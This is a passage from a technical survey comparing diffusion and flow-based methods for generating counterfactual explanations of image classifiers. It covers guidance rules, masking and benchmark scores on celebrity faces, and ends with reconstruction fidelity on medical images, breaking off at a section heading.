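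More worryingly, CoLa-DCE switches off the channel restriction for the last 50 steps and uses the full gradient. Motzkus and colleagues report that this raises the flip rate without changing FID or visibly changing the content of the images. They describe it as refinement, for example of edges. But a flip without a visible change suggests that the flip is adversarial. If the run starts at step 191, as in LDCE, the unrestricted gradient acts for about a quarter of it, at the low noise levels where the generator fills in fine detail. The paper doesn't give the flip rate without this phase, so it is unclear how much of the 82.1% flip rate depends on it.

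The restriction itself offers little protection either. An imperceptible pattern can also excite a single channel, because the gradient $\partial g_j/\partial x$ passes through the same network and can be as noisy as the gradient of the final score.

Motzkus and colleagues checked whether the edits changed the channels they had selected by comparing attributions before and after. The selected channels changed far more than randomly chosen ones. This shows that the guidance affected the intended channels, but an adversarial change to the same channels would also have passed the check.

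### SCE-LITE-HQ: guidance from a smoothed copy

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) trains a second network $\hat f$ to imitate the classifier and follows the gradient of this copy instead of filtering the classifier's own. The idea comes from the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), an earlier method by Bender and colleagues that used dataset-specific generators. The copy is meant to keep the search from exploiting the classifier's local quirks. Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of each image would be ideal, because small fluctuations would cancel and leave the broad trend, but this would be very slow for images. The method therefore trains a copy that is smooth from the start.

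The copy has the same architecture as the classifier, but with activation functions that have fewer abrupt changes in slope. Its training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat f(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixUp}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LS}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Adv}}.$$

- The first term penalises differences between the copy's predicted probabilities and the classifier's.
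- MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, which pushes the copy towards changing steadily between examples.
- Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with something slightly lower, which discourages extreme confidence and steep gradients.
- Adversarial training searches for the small perturbation that most increases the copy's loss and then trains the copy to classify the perturbed image correctly.

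Only the first term contains $f$. Zeid and Bender define the other terms using the training labels, so these terms pull the copy towards the correct answers rather than the classifier's. If the classifier makes a mistake that isn't in the labels, the copy may partly correct it, and the explanation would then miss the mistake.

Training the copy also requires images of the kind the classifier works on, so an auditor without such images still couldn't use the method. DVCE's robust classifier has the same drawback, but in DVCE the target classifier's gradient limits the robust classifier's influence. In SCE-LITE-HQ, the target classifier influences the edit only through what the copy has learned from it.

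### Rectified flow

For photographs, SCE-LITE-HQ uses Stable Diffusion 3, the generator that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. It is a rectified flow model, a type of generator that Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) proposed in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Such a model mixes the encoded picture and the noise in a simpler way than a diffusion model:

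$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, $z_t$ moves in a straight line from the picture to the noise at the constant velocity $\epsilon - z_0$. The network $v_\theta(z_t,t)$ learns to predict this velocity, again by minimizing a squared error. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. A step of size $\Delta$ gives $z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(z_t,t)$. If the path is straight, one large step is as accurate as many small ones.

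A one-step estimate of the clean picture follows directly:

$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t).$$

If the network predicted the exact velocity, the estimate would be $(1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon - t(\epsilon - z_0) = z_0$. But many lines between pictures and noise pass through the same point $z_t$, so the point doesn't determine which line it came from. Liu and colleagues show that the best possible prediction is the average velocity of these lines. The estimate is therefore the average of the clean pictures that could have led to $z_t$, like the clean estimate of a diffusion model.

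Suppose the only two "pictures" are the numbers −1 and 1, equally common, and that $z_t = 0$ at $t = 0.5$. Either the picture was 1 and the noise −1, or the reverse. The velocity was −2 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the network predicts their average, 0, and the estimate is $0 - 0.5\times 0 = 0$, which is neither picture.

Because of this averaging, a trained model's paths generally bend. Liu and colleagues straighten them by training again on pairs that each combine a noise sample with the picture the model produced from it.

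Zeid and Bender argue that rectified flow's straight, deterministic paths make the search for a counterfactual more stable, but they don't compare generators to test this. When Esser and colleagues compared 61 ways of training a generator, plain rectified flow had a worse average rank than the noise prediction used in earlier latent diffusion models (5.67 against 2.88). Rectified flow ranked best, with an average of 1.54, when they shifted its training towards intermediate noise levels. The advantage was largest when the sampler took only five steps, so the clearest benefit for counterfactuals would be speed.

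### From gradient to edit

SCE-LITE-HQ adds noise to the encoded photograph and then repeats the following steps.

1. Predict the velocity, take a step towards the clean picture, and compute the one-step estimate $\hat z_t$.
2. Decode the estimate, give it to the smoothed copy, and compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to $\hat z_t$.
3. Add the gradients of an L1 and an L2 distance between $z_t$ and the encoded original, and subtract the weighted sum from $z_t$.
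4. Use a mask to restore the regions that have hardly changed.

LDCE takes its gradient with respect to the noisy state $z_t$, so it has to backpropagate through the denoising network. SCE-LITE-HQ takes the gradient with respect to the denoised estimate and applies it unchanged to $z_t$, a shortcut from FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. This saves a lot of computation with a large generator, but Bender and colleagues point out that backpropagating through a diffusion model suppresses parts of the gradient that lead away from realistic images. Without that suppression, SCE-LITE-HQ depends more on the smoothness of its copy of the classifier.

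The algorithm gives the generator only the noisy image and the time, so there is no prompt that could add features of the target class by itself. This is an important advantage over LDCE, TIME and DiG-IN, which also use general-purpose generators.

The method uses masks to keep the edit local and to make later counterfactuals differ from earlier ones. While generating the first counterfactual, it compares the current estimate with the photograph, blurs the pixel differences slightly, and restores the original pixels wherever the blurred difference is below a threshold. For later counterfactuals, it adds up the changes from earlier ones and blocks the regions they affected, so the search has to find another way to flip the label. If the first edit darkens a person's blond hair, for instance, the second has to change something else.

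The formula for the second mask seems to have its inequality reversed. As written, it selects the regions that earlier edits left unchanged, and the restoring rule would then confine the new edit to the same place as before. The code presumably does the opposite. Even with the inequality corrected, the mask works by location, so it can't separate two features in the same place, such as the colour and length of someone's hair.

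### The ablation, and who does the scoring

Zeid and Bender tested how much the copy matters for a blond-hair classifier by changing only the source of the gradient. They report the non-adversarial rate, the share of successful edits that also flip a smoothed classifier's prediction, and the non-adversarial flip rate, the share of all images for which the edit flips the smoothed classifier's prediction. Diversity measures how differently two edits of the same photograph change its facial attributes.

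| Source of the gradient | Non-adversarial rate | Non-adversarial flip rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier itself | 44.4% | 28.0% | 75.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 56.0% | 61.3 |
| SmoothDiff | 52.2% | 35.0% | 75.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 55.4% | 36.0% | 74.6 |
| Smoothed copy | 86.7% | 72.0% | 62.4 |

The rise from 44.4% to 86.7% is weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring favours the copy. Zeid and Bender trained the scoring classifier in much the same way as the one that guides the edits. Even if it starts from different random weights, as in the SCE paper, both networks learn from the same teacher with the same four terms. They probably share many biases, and some adversarial changes that fool one would also fool the other. The 86.7% therefore measures how well edits transfer to a classifier very similar to the one that guided them, and doesn't establish that 86.7%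 of the edits are free of adversarial changes.

The scoring can also make the opposite error and count a correct edit as adversarial. This can happen when the edit reveals a fine texture that the original classifier relies on but a smoothed network ignores.

Still, the shared scoring can't explain the whole gain. SmoothGrad achieves most of the improvement, reaching 80.0%, without a copy, by averaging the original classifier's gradient over several noisy versions of the image. This is good evidence that smoothing also helps the original classifier's gradient, at least by this measure.

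The table can also be used to work out the ordinary flip rate, which doesn't depend on the smoothed classifier's labels. It is the second rate divided by the first, provided that the second counts only images that flip both networks. In every row of the ablation, the result fits a whole number of images out of 100. On that assumption, the smoothed copy's gradient flipped the original classifier's label for 83 images, compared with 70 for SmoothGrad and 63 for the original classifier's own gradient.

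Bender and colleagues had found something similar with SCE on simple synthetic images of squares, where the flip rate fell from 100% to 2% without the copy. Apparently the search often gets stuck when it follows the raw gradient.

The loss of diversity may be harmless. Two adversarial changes can score as highly diverse because they happen to alter unrelated attributes, so part of the raw gradient's diversity score of 75.5 may be noise.

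A fairer test would score the edits with networks that the method did not use, as Väth and colleagues did for DVCE. One could also train a copy without smoothing and with a different architecture. If the edits flipped that copy's prediction too, similar training could not explain the agreement.

### CLEAR: splitting the classifier's force

The remaining method, *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), goes back to using the target classifier's own gradient. The generator moves a noisy state towards a natural picture while the classifier pushes it towards the target class, and the two can conflict. CLEAR therefore weakens the part of the classifier's push that directly opposes the generator and keeps the rest.

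It uses the same straight-line mixture as rectified flow, but time runs the other way, from noise at $t=0$ to the picture at $t=1$. The velocity $v_t$ therefore points towards the picture. CLEAR starts at $t = 0.6$ and takes 20 steps. At each step, it computes the classifier's force $u_t = -\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$ on the one-step estimate and splits it into a part along the velocity and a part at right angles to it:

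$$u_\parallel = \frac{\langle u_t, v_t\rangle}{\|v_t\|_2^2}\,v_t, \qquad u_\perp = u_t - u_\parallel.$$

If the inner product is negative, the force opposes the flow. CLEAR then calculates how much of the opposing part to remove:

$$\beta_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{-\cos(u_t,v_t)}{\tau},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \hat u_t = u_\perp + (1-\beta_t)\,u_\parallel.$$

With the default $\tau = 0.5$, it removes nothing up to an angle of 90°, everything from 120° on, and a growing share in between. Finally, it adds the force to the velocity but doesn't let it become longer than the velocity itself:

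$$\hat v_t = v_t + \alpha_t\hat u_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \min\!\left(8,\;\frac{\|v_t\|_2}{\|\hat u_t\|_2}\right).$$

In two dimensions, let the velocity be $(10, 0)$ and the classifier's force $(-7, 24)$. The force has length 25, so the cosine is $-7/25 = -0.28$ and $\beta = 0.28/0.5 = 0.56$. CLEAR keeps 44% of the opposing part, which gives $\hat u = (-3.08, 24)$. Its length is 24.2, so the limit applies and $\alpha = 10/24.2 = 0.41$. The new velocity is about $(8.7, 9.9)$. It would have been $(7.2, 9.6)$ with the full force and $(10, 10)$ with the opposing part removed. The edit therefore moves towards a natural picture somewhat faster than with the full force, and the sideways movement is roughly the same in all three cases.

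Zeng and colleagues chose flow models because these explicitly predict a direction, called the velocity, whereas a diffusion model's step depends on the sampler. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience, because Esser and colleagues give a formula that converts a noise prediction into a velocity. One could therefore try the same split with older versions of Stable Diffusion.

### How often do the classifier and the generator conflict?

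Zeng and colleagues measured the conflict in five tasks, two with faces (smile and age) and three with pairs of ImageNet animals. They found frequent conflicts in all five. Conflicts became more common towards the end, when the target class should already be visible and the researchers had expected the two directions to agree more.

The strength of the conflicts, measured as $\|u_\parallel\|/\|v_t\|$, followed a different course. For the animals, it was high at first and fell quickly. For the faces, it started lower, peaked in the middle and then fell. Zeng and colleagues suggest that turning a horse into a zebra requires a large correction early, while a smile causes the most conflict as it emerges. Part of the late decline may reflect the classifier's growing confidence, which shrinks its gradient.

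A random force would oppose the velocity half of the time, so the strength of the opposition is more informative than its frequency. At 256 by 256 pixels, the compressed image has 4,096 numbers. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, and their cosine averages about 0.012 in magnitude. CLEAR would remove only about 2.5% of the opposing part of a random force. In the experiments, it removed 11.2% to 16.7%, depending on the task. If all conflicts were equally strong, this would mean cosines between −0.06 and −0.08. The opposition is therefore several times stronger than chance would produce.

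But at a cosine of −0.08, the angle is 95° and the opposing part is only 8% as long as the whole force, so removing a sixth of it changes the force by little more than 1%. Such a correction would probably have little effect unless a few steps have much stronger conflicts than the average. The example images support the idea that a few strong conflicts explain the effect, since strong conflicts led to visible differences even when they were rare, while frequent weak ones did not.

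The ablation, on 256-pixel faces and the smile classifier, does show a clear effect:

| Version | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |
| Keep all of the opposing part | 4.47 | 2.16 | 99.7% |
| Remove all of it | 3.66 | 1.63 | 95.6% |
| Mask fixed at the start | 3.40 | 1.57 | 93.7% |
| No mask on the image for the classifier | 9.74 | 3.07 | 99.6% |
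| No mask on the compressed image | 6.42 | 2.48 | 92.8% |
| No pasting of original pixels | 3.52 | 1.61 | 99.6% |

CLEAR applies the classifier's guidance only inside a mask (lower half of the table). At each step, it uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a classifier's prediction, to find the most important pixels for the target class. It keeps the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for animals, then selects the largest connected region and expands it slightly to form the mask. At the end, CLEAR restores the original pixels outside the mask.

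Two of CLEAR's masking steps affect FID more than its handling of conflicts does, so much of its realism, including the best FID in its comparison on faces, comes from limiting where the edit can happen. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method keeps pixels outside the mask unchanged by design, and that this doesn't prove the mask is in the right place.

This mask improves on DiG-IN's because it depends on the classifier's response rather than the object's outline. If a classifier recognised a crab by the sand, the mask could move to the sand. But it can cover only one connected region at a time, so an explanation that needs both the eyes and the mouth may be incomplete.

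The value of $\tau$ also needs to be chosen with care. At $\tau = 1$, which weakens most conflicts half as much, FID rises to 4.28, nearly as high as with the full force. At $\tau = 0.25$, the flip rate drops to 95.2%. Zeng and colleagues used $\tau = 0.5$ for all tasks but tested other values only on smiles.

These results come from generators trained on single datasets, not from a text-to-image model. CLEAR uses two generators that Dao, Phung and colleagues (2023) trained for *Flow Matching in Latent Space*, one on CelebA-HQ and one on ImageNet. Both work in the compressed space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and the ImageNet model runs without its class labels. The experiments therefore test the guidance rule under favourable conditions. Stable Diffusion 3 also predicts a velocity, so the rule would be easy to transfer, but it is an open question whether that velocity is as useful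 a reference for faces as one from a generator trained only on faces.

### What counts as a meaningful gradient?

The methods differ most in what they trust to separate a meaningful gradient from a meaningless one:

| Method | Standard | Effect on the classifier's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| LDCE | The generator's response to a prompt | Removes cells that disagree |
| CoLa-DCE | The classifier's most relevant channels, plus LDCE's standard | Removes the contributions of other channels |
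| SCE-LITE-HQ | A smoothed copy of the classifier | Replaces it with the copy's gradient |
| CLEAR | The direction of the generative flow | Weakens the part that opposes the flow |

In the earlier example, two smile classifiers give the same labels, but one relies on the mouth and the other on the cheeks. A prompt does not distinguish between them. If the generator associates "smiling" mainly with the mouth, LDCE's filter will tend to discard what is distinctive about the cheek classifier. Of the four standards, only Farid and colleagues' prompt brings in outside knowledge of what the class looks like, which makes the edits recognisable but less specific to the classifier.

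CoLa-DCE takes its channels from the classifier itself, so they would differ between the two smile classifiers. This makes them the standard most specific to the classifier, but also the weakest protection against invisible patterns, because a classifier that responds to such patterns does so through its channels.

The smoothed copy addresses the classifier's quirks, and the blond-hair results suggest that it works. But the copy may rely on different features than the original classifier does. If mouths and cheeks nearly always change together in the training images, a copy of the cheek classifier could match its predictions using the mouth. The edits would then change the mouth, and some would fail to flip the original classifier, so a low ordinary flip rate would be a warning sign. TIME has a similar weakness, but the copy has more information to learn from because it is trained on the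 classifier's probabilities, not only its labels.

The flow in CLEAR contains no information about the target class, so a word can't make it favour the mouth over the cheeks. But it filters very little, because almost all of the classifier's force is at right angles to the flow and passes unchanged, including any adversarial part that lies there. CLEAR's other safeguards, the limit on the force and the mask, restrict the edit's strength and location, but an adversarial change can be weak and local. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether other classifiers agree with the edited labels.

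The four methods use different generators, masks and test images, so we can't tell from their published scores which standard is best. To compare them, one could apply all four standards to the same classifier using Stable Diffusion 3, keep the masks and guidance strength fixed, and test the edits on independently trained networks.

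## What is gained by not training a generator, and what is lost in quality?

The clearest gain is that an explanation can be made without a collection of images. The text version of LDCE needs only the target classifier, a prompt, Stable Diffusion and the photograph to explain. Farid and colleagues describe it as the only method in their comparison with no component trained on the same kind of data as the classifier. TIME and SCE-LITE-HQ also avoid training a generator, but they still need a collection of images.

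One generator can also cover many subjects. LDCE used the same copy of Stable Diffusion for ImageNet, celebrity faces, pets and flowers, and for classifiers as different as a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained without labels. The evidence is weaker for pets and flowers, where Farid and colleagues show example edits, such as a moon orchid turned into a rose, but no scores.

Not training a generator makes preparation much faster. Jeanneret and colleagues report that TIME trains in hours, while DiME and ACE take days, and they ran TIME on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card. For a two-class task, TIME's tokens take 2,400 training steps in total, compared with 120,000 for the generator ACE uses on the larger face images. The steps don't take equal compute, but TIME adjusts only a few thousand numbers. Its advantage shrinks if someone wants to explain every class of a large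 classifier, because each class needs its own tokens.

The last gain is resolution. SCE-LITE-HQ edits portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a size that Stable Diffusion 3 already handles. In one example, an edit for a blond-hair classifier also changed the eye colour, a change that FastDiME did not make on a smaller copy of the portrait. But Zeid and Bender measured their scores on faces at 128 by 128 pixels, far below the size that suits this generator. At high resolution, they give only example pictures as evidence.

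### Scores on celebrity faces

Most of these methods have been tested on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The table gives results for the same smile and age classifier at 256 by 256 pixels. Zeng and colleagues collected most of the figures, and Jeanneret and colleagues measured ACE without its last step. "Face-trained" marks generators trained specifically on faces, and "original pixels" marks methods that restore the photograph outside the edited region.

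| Task | Method | Face-trained | Original pixels | FID | sFID | Face verification | Attributes changed | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | DiME | Yes | No | 18.1 | 27.7 | 96.7% | 2.63 | 0.65 | 97.0% |
| | ACE, last step removed | Yes | No | 26.1 | 36.8 | 99.9% | 2.33 | 0.47 | 95.7% |
| | ACE | Yes | Yes | 3.21 | 20.2 | 100% | 1.56 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| | TIME | No | No | 11.0 | 23.8 | 96.6% | 2.97 | 0.63 | 97.1% |
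| | LDCE, text | No | No | 13.6 | 25.8 | 99.1% | 2.44 | 0.34 | not reported |
| | MaskDiME | Yes | Yes | 2.51 | 18.1 | 100% | 1.41 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| | CLEAR | Yes | Yes | 2.18 | 17.4 | 100% | 1.30 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| Age | DiME | Yes | No | 18.7 | 27.8 | 95.0% | 2.10 | 0.56 | 97.0% |
| | ACE, last step removed | Yes | No | 24.6 | 38.0 | 99.6% | 1.95 | 0.46 | 98.7% |
| | ACE | Yes | Yes | 5.31 | 21.7 | 99.6% | 1.53 | 0.40 | 95.0% |
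| | TIME | No | No | 20.9 | 32.9 | 79.3% | 4.19 | 0.31 | 89.9% |
| | LDCE, text | No | No | 14.2 | 25.6 | 98.0% | 2.12 | 0.33 | not reported |
| | MaskDiME | Yes | Yes | 4.43 | 19.4 | 100% | 1.82 | 0.63 | 99.6% |
| | CLEAR | Yes | Yes | 4.11 | 19.0 | 100% | 1.38 | 0.67 | 100% |

(ACE is the variant that penalises the L1 distance.)

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) is a faster version of DiME that replaces the inner denoising runs with the one-step clean estimate and confines the edit to a mask. At each step, it computes the classifier's gradient on the current estimate and selects the pixels with the largest values (the top 5% for smiles and 10% for age). It applies the guided step to those pixels and resets the rest to the original photograph with the matching amount of noise. A second, smaller mask limits how much of the edit reaches the classifier at the next step.

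CLEAR, which uses a face-trained generator, has a smile FID about a sixth of LDCE's, but face training may not explain the whole gap. Every method with a very low FID also restores original pixels, and no method in the table combines that step with a general-purpose generator.

### How much of the lead comes from pasted pixels?

ACE's last step lowers the FID for the smile attribute from 26.1 to 3.21 and barely changes the flip rate, with the same generator and classifier.

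Split FID (sFID) is meant to correct for this, but ACE's sFID also falls, from 36.8 to 20.2. This is because the pasted regions come from real photographs and have the same sharpness and grain as the real images in the other half of the split.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on smaller face images. With strong guidance, their method had an FID of 15.94 without masks and 0.71 with them. Both versions again used the same generator, and both flipped every label. They acknowledge that FID may be biased when large parts of an image stay unmodified. The final pasting matters less for CLEAR, presumably because its other masks already confine the edit.

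Restoring pixels is legitimate because a counterfactual should change as little as possible. With it, ACE changed an average of 1.56 attributes instead of 2.33. But it would work with any generator. Saifullah and colleagues already used it on LDCE's document edits, and it would probably help LDCE and TIME on faces too.

Among the methods that don't restore pixels, the general-purpose generators do well. On smiles, TIME and LDCE have better FID and sFID than both DiME and the shortened ACE. On age, LDCE is still better than both, and TIME is between them. LDCE's flip rate on faces is missing, so its FID could have been measured on an easier subset.

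### What the table can and can't attribute to the generator

CLEAR and LDCE differ in their guidance, masks, number of steps, pasting and the images their generators were trained on. Without the mask on the image that its classifier sees, CLEAR's smile FID rises to 9.74, which closes most of the gap to LDCE's 13.6. The face-trained generator may account for part of the remaining gap, but these rows don't show how much.

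TIME and LDCE use versions of the same generator, so a weakness that only one of them has probably doesn't come from the generator. TIME's age edits are the worst in the table at preserving identity. About one face in five no longer matches the original person, and more than four attributes change on average. LDCE preserves 98.0% of identities on the same task, so TIME's loss seems to come from its strong, unmasked change of prompt. On smiles, LDCE does worse, with a COUT of 0.34 against TIME's 0.63.

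LDCE's two versions on ImageNet give better evidence about the generator's effect because they use the same algorithm. FID was about 50% higher (worse) with Stable Diffusion than with the generator trained on ImageNet, at about the same flip rate. Here the general-purpose generator does lose some realism, although the Stable Diffusion version also uses a sentence instead of a class label as the condition, and different hand-tuned settings.

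SCE-LITE-HQ can also be compared fairly closely with its predecessor, SCE, which uses dataset-specific generators. For a blond-hair classifier, the edit also flipped a separate smoothed classifier for 90% of photographs with SCE and 72% with SCE-LITE-HQ. For a smile classifier, the figures were 70% and 71%. SCE's two edits of the same photograph were more diverse in both tasks. Zeid and Bender attribute SCE's lead to its task-specific generator and call the lead slight, which understates the gap of 18 percentage points on blond hair. The lead may also be partly due to other differences, because they ran SCE-LITE-HQ's generator, Stable Diffusion 3, far below its usual resolution, and the two methods compute their gradients differently.

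ACE, which uses its own generator trained on faces, scored 96% on smiles but 44% on blond hair in the same test, so the choice of generator alone doesn't determine the result.

General-purpose generators do worse on crowded scenes. Jeanneret and colleagues tested TIME on a classifier that decides from a street scene whether a car should stop or move forward. TIME flipped 81.8% of the labels with an FID of 51.5, while ACE flipped 99.9% with an FID of 1.02. ACE again benefits from pasting, but TIME also changed most of the scene, and its images scored only 0.77 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.997 for ACE. Farid and colleagues report distorted bodies and faces, with worse distortion when the picture contained several objects. They attribute most of this to Stable Diffusion and expect newer generators to help.

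### Running times

Times from different papers don't compare. ACE took 62 seconds per face on Jeanneret and colleagues' hardware and 184 seconds per ImageNet picture on the newer graphics card that Farid and colleagues used. Only measurements from the same machine are useful:

| Measured by | Hardware | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | RTX 3090 | ImageNet | LDCE, text: 156 s for four; DVCE: 210 s for four; ACE: 184 s for one |
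| Jeanneret and colleagues | GTX 1080 | Faces | TIME: 45 s; ACE: 62 s; DiME: 163 s |
| Guo and colleagues | V100 | Faces, 128 pixels | MaskDiME: over 30 times faster than DiME, 2.5 times faster than FastDiME |
| Zeng and colleagues | MI250X | Faces, 256 pixels | CLEAR: 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME, 58.1 times faster than DiME |

LDCE's 156 seconds come to 39 seconds per image. Farid and colleagues used the largest batch that fitted in memory, so ACE's heavy memory use puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

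TIME's 45 seconds apply to its deepest setting, $\tau = 35$, and apparently to a single attempt. But TIME tries up to four settings. If the time is proportional to the depth, a face that needs all four attempts for a smile takes $45 \times (25+30+35+35)/35 \approx 161$ seconds. The average can be estimated from the flip rates that Jeanneret and colleagues measured at each setting. Assume that a face which flips at one setting would also flip at every stronger one. Then 69.9% of faces need a second attempt, 26.0% a third and 7.1% a fourth, for an average of

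$$\frac{45}{35}\,\big(25 + 0.699\times 30 + 0.260\times 35 + 0.071\times 35\big) \approx 74 \text{ seconds}.$$

That is more than the 62 seconds reported for ACE, so TIME's speed advantage in use is doubtful. (DiME also retries with stronger guidance, so 163 seconds may understate its cost as well.)

Zeng and colleagues also timed LDCE on their machine and found CLEAR substantially faster. Much of the difference must come from the number of steps. CLEAR runs its generator for 20 steps with one prediction each, while LDCE's face setting needs about 400 predictions. This advantage comes from the sampler, and a general-purpose flow model could have it too.

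None of these times includes training. Guo and colleagues call MaskDiME training-free, and CLEAR needs no training either, but only because both use face and ImageNet generators that other researchers had already trained and published.

### Training only a decoder

Another option is to train a smaller part of the generator and make each edit with very little compute. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced DiDAE, which keeps a pretrained image encoder such as CLIP fixed. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding $z$. DiDAE trains only the diffusion decoder that turns embeddings back into pictures, and it does this once for each kind of image, not for each classifier.

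To explain a classifier, the method first fits a linear score $w^\top z$ that imitates its output. It then inverts the photograph to a noise pattern, shifts the embedding along a direction $v_k$ that stands for something like hair colour, and decodes the result from the same noise:

$$z' = z + \delta\, v_k, \qquad \delta = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}.$$

This choice of $\delta$ negates the score. With $w = (2,1)$, $z = (1,1)$ and $v_k = (1,0)$, the score is 3 and $\delta$ is −3, so the new embedding is $(-2,1)$ and its score is −3. If the direction barely affects the score, $\delta$ becomes very large and the decoder receives an embedding unlike that of any real picture. The extended version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), therefore moves the embedding only to the edge of the range found in validation images.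 It also uses a more exact inversion.

DiDAE computes no gradients and can reuse one inversion for any number of edits. On an A100 graphics card, the extended version made 14.3 counterfactuals per second for a blond-hair classifier, compared with 1.5 for FastDiME, 0.03 for ACE and 0.02 for DiME and SCE. On synthetic squares it made 47.8 per second. But on tissue images, with a latent diffusion decoder, it made 0.35 per second, slightly fewer than FastDiME.

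DiDAE is fast, but its edits are less reliable. In the blond-hair test, 58.9% of them flipped both the classifier and a separately trained copy, compared with 96.5% for SCE, though DiDAE's edits were much more diverse. ImageNet is harder. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, edits along one direction crossed the linear score's boundary 309 times, but only four of the decoded pictures flipped the real classifier and moved the intended feature. Bender and colleagues add that many successful ImageNet edits recompose the whole scene. The linear score also can't represent a feature that the classifier uses and the encoder ignores.

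### When is the general-purpose generator the better choice?

Whether training a specialised generator saves time depends on how many images need editing. Suppose, with made-up figures, that training takes three days and then saves 40 seconds per edit. It would take about 6,500 edits to recover the training time. Stable Diffusion would therefore be better for examining a few hundred misclassified photographs, but someone who needs thousands of edits to retrain a classifier would have reason to train a generator.

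Specialised generators for faces and ImageNet are available to download, and methods that use them score best. On these measures, there is little reason to prefer Stable Diffusion for such images, except to work at high resolution. The case for Stable Diffusion is strongest for subjects that are common in web photographs but have no published generator of their own, such as dog breeds or car models, especially when the classifier's training images are private. Even then, it makes sense to restore the original pixels outside the edit and check that the classifier still gives the new label.

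## What happens when the images are unlike those the generator was trained on?

Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures on the web, which include many dogs and cars but few mammograms or tissue slides, so Farid and colleagues expected LDCE to do worse on biomedical images. This mismatch can cause three failures, each of which can produce its own kind of false explanation: the autoencoder may fail to reproduce the image, the denoising network may make it look more like the photographs in the training data, and the name of the target class may have little or no meaning for the generator.

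### The autoencoder

*Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* makes the basic point that a latent diffusion model can't be more accurate than its autoencoder, because every output passes through the decoder (*Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) worked with brain scans). To measure the loss, one encodes an image and decodes it again without changing anything. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, did this with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on chest X-rays from two collections, and *SD-FSMIS* (2026) reports the same test on abdominal scans:

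| Images | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 35.1 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 31.5 | 0.85 |
| Abdominal MRI | 34.2 | 0.91 |
| Abdominal CT | 27.5 | 0.82 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the typical pixel error on a logarithmic scale. A value of 35 means an error of about 1.8% of the brightness range, and 27.5 means about 4.2%. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images.

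The autoencoder reconstructed X-rays well, considering that it learned from web pictures. A radiologist scored 100 of the reconstructions, which averaged 4.5 out of 5, with none below 3. But the small text in the corner of the X-rays was scrambled in almost every case, and a classifier might well use that text. If the classifier has learned that a certain hospital's marker usually goes with disease, scrambling the marker could be enough to flip the label to "healthy". A person comparing the two images would probably notice some change in the lungs and mistakenly think it caused the flip.

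The distortions vary with the kind of image. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models beat GANs on Medical Images* (2022) found that its own autoencoder slightly altered veins in pictures of the eye, shifted colours in tissue images and blurred letters on X-rays.

Two papers tested how such errors affect classification. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructed tissue images with several autoencoders, including one from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found only a minimal drop in classification performance. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026), classifiers trained on reconstructed medical images matched those trained on the originals. This shows that the diagnostic information survives reconstruction, but a counterfactual has to explain a fixed classifier trained on originals, and the errors could still change that classifier's predictions.

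In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) kept the classifiers fixed and passed 520 crops of breast lesions through two autoencoders they had trained on mammograms. The reconstructions had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals of about 0.98 or higher. For the benign-or-malignant decision, the AUC (the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one) changed by at most 0.005, but 10% to 16% of individual predictions flipped, mostly in borderline cases. A counterfactual explains a single prediction, so a nearly unchanged AUC doesn't show that reconstruction preserved the prediction being explained.

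Training the autoencoder on images from the domain reduces its reconstruction error. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, fine-tuning a medical autoencoder raised its average PSNR from 29.9 to 38.9, which means the typical error fell from 3.2% to 1.1% of the brightness range. That autoencoder belongs to a family described in *MedVAE* (2025), and some autoencoders in the family start from weights learned on ordinary photographs. Newer general-purpose autoencoders may need less of this training. *UniMedVL* (2025) reports competitive reconstructions of eight kinds of medical image using the unmodified autoencoder from FLUX, a more recent text-to-image model.

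### The denoiser

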